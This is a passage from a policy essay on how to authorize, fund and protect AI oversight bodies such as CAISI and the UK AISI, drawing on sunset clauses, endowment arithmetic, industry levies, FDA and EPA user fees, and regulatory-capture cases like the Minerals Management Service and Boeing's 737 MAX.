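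Even Texas nearly let five agencies lapse in 2017, when its legislature adjourned without extending them. One was the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. The lieutenant governor had held up the extension bill to gain leverage in unrelated disputes, and the governor had to call a special session to save the board.

The record in Congress is weaker. Congress did seriously review CFATS before renewing it in 2014, after years of complaints about slow inspections, and the renewal changed the program. The later extensions mostly postponed a decision, as the one that failed in 2023 would have. When the 2015 cyber law came up for renewal, a House committee drafted updates and approved them unanimously. More than a year later, Congress has passed only short extensions. The $500 billion for programs with expired authorizations of appropriations also suggests that an expiration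 date alone does not make Congress review a program. Somebody needs the time and staff to do the review, as the Texas commission has.

### Keeping the review without the lapse

A legislature can require a review of an oversight body without making the body's survival depend on a vote. Existing laws do this in several ways.

- **Let only the spending authorization expire.** Congress then has a date for reconsidering the budget, but the body keeps its legal powers if nobody acts.
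- **Extend the authority automatically.** Under the General Education Provisions Act, many US education programs get one more year if Congress hasn't renewed or repealed them in time.
- **Set a date for a review and no end date.** The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. The office keeps its duties whatever the result.
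- **Reverse the vote.** In a 1990 law on closing military bases, an independent commission's list took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days. An oversight law could let a body continue unless both chambers voted to end it.
- **Allow time to close.** An agency that Texas abolishes normally has a year to finish its business, so it can hand over records and cases.

All of these give up some of the pressure that makes sunset clauses attractive. If a body continues regardless of its review, legislators can ignore the review, and the Commission will in effect be reviewing one of its own departments. Automatic extension seems the best compromise for a young AI institute. Legislators still face a deadline every few years, but if the vote is blocked, the institute continues under its old mandate. The law should assign the review to an outside auditor and schedule it for a year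 before the deadline, so that the findings are ready when the debate starts.

These clauses protect legal authority only. The institute would still need an appropriation.

### Bills to put CAISI into law

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, by 29 votes to 0, according to the committee's record. The text before the committee, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would establish CAISI within NIST by statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would test AI systems for threats to national and economic security, using voluntary agreements when it needs a developer's cooperation. It would have no power to make or enforce rules.

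The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but a sunset clause would end the center's statutory authority five years after the bill becomes law. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, that authority would end in January 2032, about eight months before the funding authorization does. The center would then have no statutory basis, though the commerce secretary might be able to keep it going without one, as happens now.

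The bill would authorize $20 million, but Congress could pass it and still appropriate only $10 million, roughly what CAISI gets today. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called even $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, telling the committee that nobody could yet know the right amount but that it would be clearer before a vote of the full House, Roll Call reported.

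The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he suggested that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed, but he didn't want the number to endanger the bill. That may be sensible, because raising a low authorization later is easier than reviving a defeated bill. But the committee didn't add money even though it added work, including standards for AI agents and assessments of how far AI has automated AI research.

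Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, on hiring. The bill lets the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil-service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The cap limits the group that CAISI is most likely to lose to AI companies, though the secretary can still hire any number of people in the usual way. A team of 15 could run a modest testing program, but probably not one that covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, foreign models and automated research at the same time.

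The bill would have prevented some of CAISI's recent trouble, because a secretary acting alone could not have changed the center's name or dropped its main duties. But it would not have protected the director whom the White House removed after four days in April 2026, because it sets no fixed term or grounds for dismissal. It also leaves publication to the director's discretion, so an administration could still press the director not to publish. It does require a yearly report to Congress on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages, which would at least make a decline easier to see.

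Other bills take different approaches:

- A bipartisan Senate bill from February, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would give the center a statute and a mission centred on voluntary best practices.
- Representative Ted Lieu's bill from April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), has a six-year sunset but authorizes only $10 million, for fiscal 2027 alone. NIST would have to establish the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so a budget without money for it would also remove the duty to have one.
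- A June discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would authorize $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions. It would also override many state AI laws.

Tying CAISI's statute to the fight over state laws is risky. A big package might help the statute pass Congress, but it would also give members who have nothing against CAISI a reason to vote no. The 2015 cyber law is stuck because it is similarly tied to a dispute about free speech.

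In July Obernolte introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and incident reports for the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of these proposals had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills, although a unanimous committee vote should help them.

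Supporters of AI oversight could also use the defence bill to secure its legal authority. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, and the last one included nearly two dozen AI provisions. Supporters of the cyber law have tried the same approach but have not yet succeeded.

Congress could remove the biggest risk in H.R. 9363 by deleting its one-sentence sunset clause. The authorization of appropriations would still run out after fiscal 2032, giving legislators a date for reconsidering the center. If they need an end date to win votes, they could add an automatic extension and a GAO review in the fourth year.

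### The UK institute

AISI also lacks a statute. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised a law that would make it an independent body and make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding. Two years later AISI is still part of DSIT.

The UK body's funding is less likely to stop suddenly than CAISI's. Each winter, Parliament approves part of the next year's spending, typically 45% of the current year's amount, so departments can keep paying staff until it approves the full budget in the summer. The UK has no equivalent of an American shutdown, and a new body doesn't have to wait for a deal between two chambers.

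A statute would give AISI less protection than the same law would give CAISI, since a British government with a majority can usually repeal what an earlier one passed. In 2011 Parliament gave ministers the power to abolish certain statutory bodies by order, without a new act. They used it in 2013 to close the Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, which had monitored the fairness of the tribunal system. Parliament still had to approve the order, so ministers had to defend the closure in public. AISI has no statute, so ministers could close it without Parliament's approval.

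## Choosing who pays and for how long

Even a permanent statute leaves open who pays for an oversight body's work. One of five common sources of money is a levy, a compulsory charge on the industry the body oversees, to fund that oversight.

| Source | What makes it stop | Who gains leverage | In a downturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | No budget passes, or the budget leaves the body out | Legislators who write the budget, and officials who decide whether to spend it | May be frozen or cut, but does not depend on AI companies' fortunes |
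| Multi-year settlement | The term ends, or a new government reopens it | The finance ministry, at each review | Usually holds until the next review |
| Industry fees or levy | The power to charge expires, or there is less to charge | The companies that pay, whenever the law needs renewal | Falls with the industry, unless the law fixes the total |
| Endowment | Investment losses or overspending | The trustees, and whoever appoints them | Loses value at once, but spending can continue |
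| Philanthropic grant | The term ends, or the donor loses interest or money | The donor, at each renewal | Falls with the donor's wealth |

### Yearly budgets and multi-year settlements

A yearly appropriation can lapse if Congress misses a deadline, as could happen to CAISI on December 11. But it doesn't depend on how AI companies or their investors are doing, and a government can borrow in a recession.

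A multi-year settlement, such as AISI's plan to March 2030, avoids most yearly arguments over funding. But the body has to absorb any rise in prices until the next review, and a review during a recession may bring deep cuts.

Congress can also approve money ahead of time. From the 1970s it approved funding two years in advance for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported US public radio and television, to protect the corporation from political pressure. In July 2025 Congress took back the $1.1 billion it had approved for the next two years, and the corporation closed.

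Another option is to let a body draw money without a yearly vote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees US lenders, takes its budget from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but in 2025 Congress, where the majority disliked the bureau's work, cut the bureau's maximum funding by nearly half. This kind of funding protects a body when Congress delays or forgets a budget vote, but not when opponents have enough votes to change the law.

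### What an endowment costs

An endowment is a sum that an organisation invests so that it can pay its expenses from the returns. It suits work that few people want to fund when attention is low, but it has to be very large.

Take a body that costs $28 million a year, the amount NIST wants for CAISI in fiscal 2027. Let C be its first-year cost, r the yearly return after inflation, and g the rate at which its costs grow on top of inflation. A fund of size E earns rE in a year. This has to cover the year's costs and also make the fund grow at the rate g, so that it can meet higher costs the next year:

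rE = C + gE

E = C / (r − g)

With a 4% return and flat costs, the fund needs $700 million. If costs grow by 2% a year, it needs $1.4 billion. The larger fund earns $56 million in the first year, spends half and reinvests half. If costs grow by 4% a year, the same rate as the return, no finite sum is enough.

A fund that has to last only 30 years can spend its capital too, so it can be smaller:

E = C × (1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))³⁰) / (r − g)

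| Cost growth above inflation | To last forever | To last 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $700 million | $484 million |
| 2% | $1.4 billion | $618 million |
| 4% | No finite sum | $808 million |

(When g equals r, the 30-year formula becomes 30C / (1 + r). All the figures assume that the body pays each year's costs at the end of the year.)

Costs are unlikely to stay flat for a body that competes with AI companies for staff and whose tests get longer and more expensive as models improve. Cheaper computing could offset some of this, but nobody can predict the growth rate of costs, g, well over decades. This makes the sum needed to fund the body forever very hard to estimate, since a rise in g from 2% to 3% doubles it to $2.8 billion. The sum for 30 years is much less sensitive to g, and 30 years is far longer than any AI oversight body has secured funding for.

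The formulas also assume a steady return. Suppose a $700 million endowment loses 20% in a crash and has $560 million left. If the body keeps spending $28 million a year, the money runs out after about 41 years, even if returns go straight back to 4%. To make the money last forever, the trustees would have to cut spending to $22.4 million a year. They would at least have years to decide, unlike those running a body with a yearly budget.

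At the scale of today's non-profits, an endowment pays for very little. If invested as an endowment, the $17 million committed to METR in 2024 would produce $680,000 a year, enough to employ about three people at the $230,000 each assumed in the budget for a small team.

An endowment doesn't need to be renewed, so it's hard for outsiders to force changes. Nesta, a British innovation agency, started in 1998 with an endowment from the National Lottery. When the government set out to cut the number of public bodies after 2010, Nesta became an independent charity and kept its endowment. An endowed AI oversight body could survive in the same way even if its tests were useless. A donor can reduce this risk by paying in stages, perhaps every ten years, with an outside review before each payment.

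### A levy on AI spending

The largest AI companies spend so much that a levy could be tiny. In October 2026 Fortune reported their planned capital spending for the year, most of it for data centres and equipment: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. That adds up to roughly $740 billion. To raise $100 million, the yearly sum that Obernolte thinks CAISI needs, a levy would take:

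$100 million / $740 billion = 0.0135%

Amazon would pay about $30 million and Meta about $20 million.

Spending on this scale may not last. US telecom companies cut their capital spending by roughly half after the boom of the late 1990s. If the same happened in AI, the amount the levy raised would depend on how the law defined it. The table is based on three years of spending at $740 billion, followed by a fall to $370 billion.

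| Design | Before the fall | First year after | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0135% of the current year's spending | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 0.0135% of average spending over three years | $100 million | $83 million | $67 million | $50 million |
| A fixed total, shared out by spending | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

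Averaging gives the body two extra years to adjust. If the total is fixed instead, the rate rises to 0.027% and the body loses no funding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission works roughly this way. Congress sets its budget, and the commission recovers most of it from the companies it licenses, so when a reactor closes, the owners of the remaining reactors pay more. The doubled rate would still be trivial for Amazon, but it would be a bigger problem if most of the payers were start-ups.

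Capital spending is easy to look up, but it's a crude measure of who creates the risk. Amazon's figure includes warehouses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so they would pay only indirectly, through higher prices. A levy on AI chip spending or AI income would be fairer, but it would need more accounting and leave more to argue about.

### Drug-review fees since 1992

The US has over 30 years of experience with a large fee of this kind. Drug companies used to complain that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to review new medicines. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge these companies fees, and in return the FDA promised faster decisions.

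FDA collected $1.458 billion this way in fiscal 2025, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. It aims to get 80% from a yearly charge on each approved product and 20% from charges on new applications, which are less predictable. FDA pools the money, so no company pays for the review of its own drug.

FDA may collect and spend the fees only if three conditions hold each year:

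1. Congress gives FDA at least as much public money as in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 the minimum was $1.59 billion and FDA received $3.52 billion.
2. An appropriations act states how much FDA may collect.
3. FDA spends at least as much public money on drug review as in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. The minimum was $288 million and FDA spent $399 million.

The first and third conditions are meant to stop Congress from using the fees to replace public money. They have only partly worked. The floor rises with inflation, but the cost of drug review has risen much faster, and fees have paid for most of the growth. Fees covered 7% of the program's costs in fiscal 1993 and 75% in fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The first condition has also become so loose that Congress could have cut FDA's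 public money by more than half in 2025 without breaking it.

An AI law could instead set the floor as a share, for example by requiring public money to cover at least half of an institute's budget. Fees could then never supply most of it. The drawback is that a 30% cut in public money would force a 30% cut in fees as well. That would make legislators think harder before cutting, but the institute would lose twice as much money if they went ahead.

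One useful side effect of the floor is that the companies defend FDA's public budget. During negotiations in November 2025, FDA asked for the third condition to let it fall 15% short of the floor, instead of 3% to 5%. It said missing the floor would be "catastrophic", according to the minutes from FDA (2025). The industry's negotiators worried that Congress would use the extra leeway to cut the budget. They refused in December because their companies could end up paying an even larger share, according to the next minutes from FDA (2025).

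A floor can also hurt work that no fee supports. *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that under the House's budget for fiscal 2026, FDA might have had to cut other programs to keep enough public money in the fee-supported ones. At an AI institute, testing new models could have a fee and a floor while research and the monitoring of older models had neither. If the budget fell short, managers would have to cut the research and monitoring first.

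FDA also keeps a reserve of fee money, which by law should cover 10 to 14 weeks of work. It needs the reserve because in some recent years it collected up to $100 million less than planned, which is nearly four weeks of spending at its fiscal 2025 rate.

### What the companies get at renewal

FDA's power to charge drug companies fees expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times. Before each renewal, FDA and the industry negotiate the agency's goals and the size of the fees. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. Many in Washington consider the renewal must-pass legislation. A lapse would endanger most of the funding for 5,153 full-time jobs and delay decisions worth a great deal to drug companies. CFATS never had that kind of support, so one senator could stop its renewal.

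The drawback of this security is that the companies help decide what FDA can afford. In the latest talks they wanted to cap the yearly inflation adjustment, which was 4.1% for fiscal 2025, at 1.5%. If costs kept rising by 4.1% a year, the cap would leave the fees worth 12% less after five years. The companies also wanted to end an adjustment for extra workload. FDA's leaders rejected both ideas.

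The proposed agreement, which FDA published in August 2026, still favours the companies in places. It limits the workload adjustment, lowers the maximum reserve and reduces the starting revenue by $48.3 million, according to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) by the law firm Akin Gump. Some of this may be reasonable, since FDA attributes the revenue reduction to administrative savings. FDA must send the agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027, and the current law expires on September 30 that year. *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that FDA doesn't expect November's elections to affect the renewal.

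Patients and consumers have a smaller part in the talks. The consumer group Public Citizen asks for "full and equal participation" for groups outside the industry in its *Comments regarding the beginning of negotiations regarding PDUFA VIII*. An AI levy could avoid much of this trouble if the law set the total and an independent auditor adjusted it for costs, without needing the companies' agreement.

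### Whether deadlines made approvals less safe

In return for the fees, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline, now ten months for most drugs and six for those that may be major advances. These deadlines may have led reviewers to approve drugs too quickly.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who also worked with Lewis on the study of agency survival, published evidence that it had. Of the drugs that FDA approved just before a deadline, 14% later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. A serious problem meant that the drug left the market or got a black-box warning, the strongest on a US drug label. FDA found mistakes in the data, and that July Carpenter published corrected figures of 15% for the 88 drugs approved near deadlines and 5% for the 226 others (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).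 That is about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few could change the result a good deal.

A larger analysis followed in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011). Drugs with a six-month deadline were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the chance had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before FDA had deadlines. Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that FDA rushed the last steps, such as settling the wording of the label.

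In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagree. They found errors in this data set too, and argue that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. In their own analysis, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and so had some stake in the answer, but FDA had already been right about errors in the first study.

There is strong evidence that approvals bunch up before deadlines, but it is still not settled whether this made drugs less safe. Drugs that are hard to judge may both take longer to review and turn out to be riskier. Even if rushed approvals did some harm, faster access to good drugs could outweigh it.

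All of this evidence is about deadlines, and a legislature can adopt the fee without the deadline. An AI institute that promised developers an answer within, say, 30 days in return for their money would probably face the same pressure. Some tests would barely fit in that time, since a single run on one of MirrorCode's largest programs took 19 days.

### Chemical-safety fees

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has charged for chemical reviews since 2018, under a 2016 law. The fees can cover up to 25% of the cost, and EPA can charge them only if Congress gives its chemical-review program at least as much as it did in fiscal 2014. Specific events trigger the fees, such as a company submitting a new chemical or EPA starting to evaluate the risks of an existing one.

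This has made the income very uneven. EPA expected $20 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026). From fiscal 2019 to 2024 it collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million a year, except in 2021, when a round of evaluations brought in $28.6 million. The six-year total was at most about $56 million, less than half of what EPA expected.

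Charging for each event also discourages the event. EPA accepts that it generally receives fewer new chemical submissions when fees are higher. The problem would be worse for AI, because US developers submit models for testing voluntarily and could avoid a fee for each test by not submitting them. A yearly charge on every large developer, whether or not it releases a model that year, would bring in steadier revenue and wouldn't discourage developers from submitting models.

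The EPA's power to collect chemical fees was due to end on September 30, 2026. A year earlier, more than 100 industry groups asked Congress for faster reviews and other changes to the law before it renewed the fees (Chemical Processing, *Industry Coalition Pushes for TSCA Changes as EPA Fee Authority Nears Expiration*, 2025). Both chambers then held hearings on drafts that would have renewed the fees for about ten years. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Congress put off the long-term renewal as the midterm elections approached. The stopgap budget that the president signed on September 2 extended the power only to December 11.

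A body that charges fees therefore still depends on Congress's budget deadlines. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) lists other programs whose authority the same stopgap extended, including surface transportation. If Congress does nothing by December 11, EPA will lose its power to charge fees. EPA could carry on for a while, because fees usually pay for only a few percent of its chemical reviews. FDA would have much more difficulty if its drug fees lapsed.

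### Money that falls with the AI market

Revenue from a levy on AI spending falls when the AI market does, and so do gifts from people whose wealth is in AI companies. An oversight body with several payers can therefore still lose most of its money at once.

The FTX Future Fund, which failed along with its parent exchange in November 2022, is the clearest warning. It had planned to give away at least $100 million that year and had committed about $160 million by September. Its whole staff resigned the day before the exchange filed for bankruptcy, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises.

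FTX's collapse also put grants that had already been paid at risk. In a US bankruptcy, the administrators can try to recover some payments from the previous two years to repay creditors. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to give back about $27 million. A grantee that had already spent its grant on salaries had to find the money elsewhere or negotiate. Fraud made the collapse worse than an ordinary market crash would be, but a crash alone can also leave a donor unable to pay.

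FTX had also invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic. The administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, all of which went toward FTX's debts. If the Future Fund had owned those shares outright, it could have paid its grantees in full several times over.

Shares in AI companies are now likely to be one of the largest sources of money for AI safety. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time. Founders and early employees of AI companies also have fortunes in shares that they may give away.

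Suppose a donor puts $1 billion of AI shares into a fund and promises an oversight body 2.8% of the fund's value each year. At first the body gets $28 million. If the shares fall by 60%, it gets $11.2 million and has to dismiss more than half its staff. If the fund instead sells $618 million of the shares at the start and puts the money into a broad mix of investments, the body can count on about 30 years of funding at the returns assumed above, and the fund can still take risks with the other $382 million.

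An oversight body has to pay the same people every month, so relying on AI shares is riskier for it than for a foundation with many uses for its money. Such a foundation can reasonably bet on the shares because they could triple. Shares in private companies can also be hard to sell, so a donor who wants to give reliably may need to start selling years ahead.

The one good reason for an oversight body to keep a few AI shares is that they would help cover its costs, which rise when AI companies do well and bid up salaries and computing prices. The body should hold the shares through a broad fund. If it instead held $500 million in a company that it tests, and a bad report took 5% off the share price, it would lose $25 million by publishing.

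Before accepting a new source of money, a manager can check what would be left after a bad year for AI. Take an institute that gets half its income from a levy on current AI spending, a quarter from holders of AI shares and a quarter from an appropriation. If spending and share prices both halve:

(50% × ½) + (25% × ½) + 25% = 62.5%

The institute loses more than a third of its income even though it has three payers. It would lose only 12.5% with a levy that raises a fixed total.

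### Spending now or saving for decades

Donors to AI oversight disagree about when to spend. Many think the next few years will decide how AI turns out, so money saved for the 2040s may arrive too late to matter. Others want to build institutions that can last, since AI systems will need checking for as long as people use them.

The amounts involved make this a real choice. With a 4% return and 2% cost growth, about $130 million can pay for either of these:

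- five years of a body that costs $28 million in the first year
- 30 years of one that costs $5.9 million in the first year, about one and a half times the eight-person team budgeted earlier

If the decisive years fall within the first five, the larger body will have almost five times the resources, but it will have closed if they come later.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an international network to look for signs of AI systems acting outside human control, using public data such as conversations that users post online. The paper argues for starting soon, partly because more AI may come to run on users' own machines, where outsiders can see less of it. It suggests that philanthropic money could pay for the network now, but it also calls for "sustained, non-industry funding". A grant of two or three years would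 not provide that, so a donor who starts such a network needs some idea of who will pay once the grant ends.

In the best-known case for patience, the economist Philip Trammell argues that most people and governments prefer to spend early, so a patient donor can often do more good by investing and later paying for what others neglect. Downs's cycle also supports waiting. Oversight bodies can look elsewhere for money while the public is worried about AI, so the same dollar may matter more after attention fades, when it may be what keeps a monitor running.

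Saved money is not certain to reach its purpose, however. Trustees change their minds, and funds collapse. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year that this happens, about the rate at which young US agencies lose their identity. With a 4% return and 2% cost growth, a dollar saved for ten years will buy on average:

(1.04 × 0.96 / 1.02)¹⁰ = 0.81

Waiting is then worthwhile only if a given amount of oversight will be at least 24% more valuable in ten years than it is today. The 4% loss rate is a guess. If it were 1%, a dollar saved for ten years would buy about 10% more oversight than a dollar spent today.

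Some evidence would favour spending sooner:

- AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, which could shorten the time until very powerful systems exist.
- Governments are about to write rules or standards that will be hard to change afterwards.
- Governments have a record of taking over projects that donors started, so a few years of grants can lead to permanent funding.

Other evidence would favour saving:

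- Progress slows, or models keep failing tests of the most dangerous abilities for years.
- Good organisations already have more money than they can use, because they can't find enough qualified people.
- Public money starts to dry up while companies go on releasing stronger models.

Tests go out of date quickly, which can support either short-term or long-term funding. Questions written this year may be useless in two years, so a large stock of them is a poor long-term investment. But the people who write them gain experience that would take years to replace.

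A donor can combine these options. With $260 million, for instance, half could pay for five years of work at $28 million a year, while the other half stayed in a reserve that could later fund a small permanent team. The donor should write down in advance what would release the reserve early, such as a lapse in public funding or a sharp rise in how much AI research AI systems do on their own. Otherwise every bad year will look like an emergency, and the reserve will be gone within a decade.

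## Keeping the body independent of those it examines

A levy can give an oversight body steady money, but the companies that pay it also control most of the models, data and expertise the body needs. Capture is therefore a risk even when funding is secure. It is also hard to recognise, since a body that often agrees with a company may simply think the company is right.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

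The best-known account of capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Voters can't vote on every regulation, but a company with millions at stake will follow the details closely. He thought industries wanted four things from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on rival products, and fixed prices.

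Established firms often gain more from barriers to entry than from subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share of the money. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

Stigler also compared the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railroads mainly on short trips, and states where the average rail journey was longer allowed heavier trucks. But limits were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where roads were better, so the railroads were not the only influence.

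Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now closely associate the article with the idea. A ProMarket reassessment published 50 years after the article lists the "as a rule" claim as the article's first weakness, because the claim goes too far.

Stigler's theory implies that capture could make AI oversight too strict as well as too lenient. A large developer might welcome a compulsory test that costs $5 million per model, because smaller rivals couldn't afford it.

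### A stricter standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. They count regulation as captured if the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and toward its own. To show this, a critic needs three things:

1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to challenge.
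2. Evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry wanted the change and did enough to plausibly cause a good part of it.

Much of the evidence usually cited for regulatory capture is weak. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to share the railroads' views as it got older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction.

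They also separate weak capture, where regulation still does more good than having none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced it. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, evidence of industry influence is usually a reason to repair an oversight body rather than close it.

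The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture "exceptionally demanding". Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest case, may not fully meet it. Because the definition requires intent, it also excludes slow drift, in which an evaluator softens its reports to stay on good terms with a company that never asked it to.

It makes sense to require strong evidence of capture before closing a body or accusing its staff. A manager can act on much weaker evidence, because rules against conflicts of interest take little to put in place and are worth having even if capture is only plausible.

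### How a body becomes dependent

- **Money.** Companies that pay for oversight can gain a say in what the overseer can afford, as they did with drug-review fees.
- **Information.** A company usually understands its own technology best, so overseers borrow its data, its standards and its explanations of what went wrong.
- **Staff and future jobs.** The people who can do the work often come from the industry, and many hope to go back to it at a higher salary.
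- **Shared ways of thinking.** James Kwak calls this cultural capture in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. Regulators tend to accept the views of people they identify with, admire or know socially, and may sincerely believe that they reached those views on their own.

### The offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, both collected revenue from offshore oil companies and enforced the safety rules they had to follow. Jaffe and Olinger (2010) reported in The Denver Post that the agency had been conflicted since its creation in 1982.

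On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011).

Two weeks later MMS finalised a rule on controlling pressure in deepwater wells. The wording came from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, and MMS had adopted the group's language dozens of times before, according to SEJ's *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure*. The rule drew two favourable comments, one from an industry committee and one from BP. Government investigators found that some inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts from oil companies.

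The case easily meets the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, since preventing blowouts is clearly in the public interest. The second part, showing a shift away from that interest, is harder to meet. Borrowing the industry's wording may still serve the public, because the industry's engineers may know the safest method. A better example comes from 1991, when MMS first considered requiring companies to run formal systems for finding and controlling hazards. The companies preferred a voluntary program, and the systems stayed voluntary until after the disaster. BP was among those that wrote to oppose a narrower requirement in 2009.

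This is good evidence of intent and action, but not of cause. Congress and several presidents also wanted more drilling and the revenue from it. *Captured by Disaster?* (Carrigan, 2014) re-examines the agency's behaviour, and a later chapter by Carrigan describes a political climate in which "drill, baby, drill" was a popular chant. MMS may have been following elected officials more than the companies. It also had only about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, so even a strict regulator would have missed a lot. Carpenter and Moss treat capture here as plausible but unproven, which seems fair.

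A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the department to divide MMS into separate offices for revenue, leasing and safety. An earlier split might not have prevented the disaster, because a separate safety office could have had the same rules and the same 55 inspectors. The national commission that investigated the disaster called "failure of industry management" the root cause (Union of Concerned Scientists, *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency*, 2017).

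The reforms have held up unevenly. Hazard-management systems became compulsory in 2010. A 2016 rule set stricter requirements for blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency. The next administration loosened the rule in 2019, and the administration after that restored only parts of it in 2023. In 2016 GAO found that the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. Salazar made the split by order, so a later secretary could reverse much of it without a vote in Congress.

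### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work under an FAA office of about 45 people.

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly its new 737 MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required the training. The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it act at lower speeds. FAA officials who set the training requirements didn't know this, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered the software, and 346 people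 died in two crashes.

The evidence of intent is stronger than in the offshore case. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. But a single deception doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires a consistent or repeated shift.

The growth of delegation is a better candidate. The FAA handed more and more work to manufacturers, and an October 2018 law, which the industry supported, encouraged it to go further. Yet flying also became much safer over those decades, so delegation did not clearly harm the public. The problem was probably that too few people at the FAA could check Boeing's work. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did delegated work said they had faced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences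 of reporting it.

A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each of these employees, bars companies from interfering with them, and makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical information. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's new arrangements had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation.

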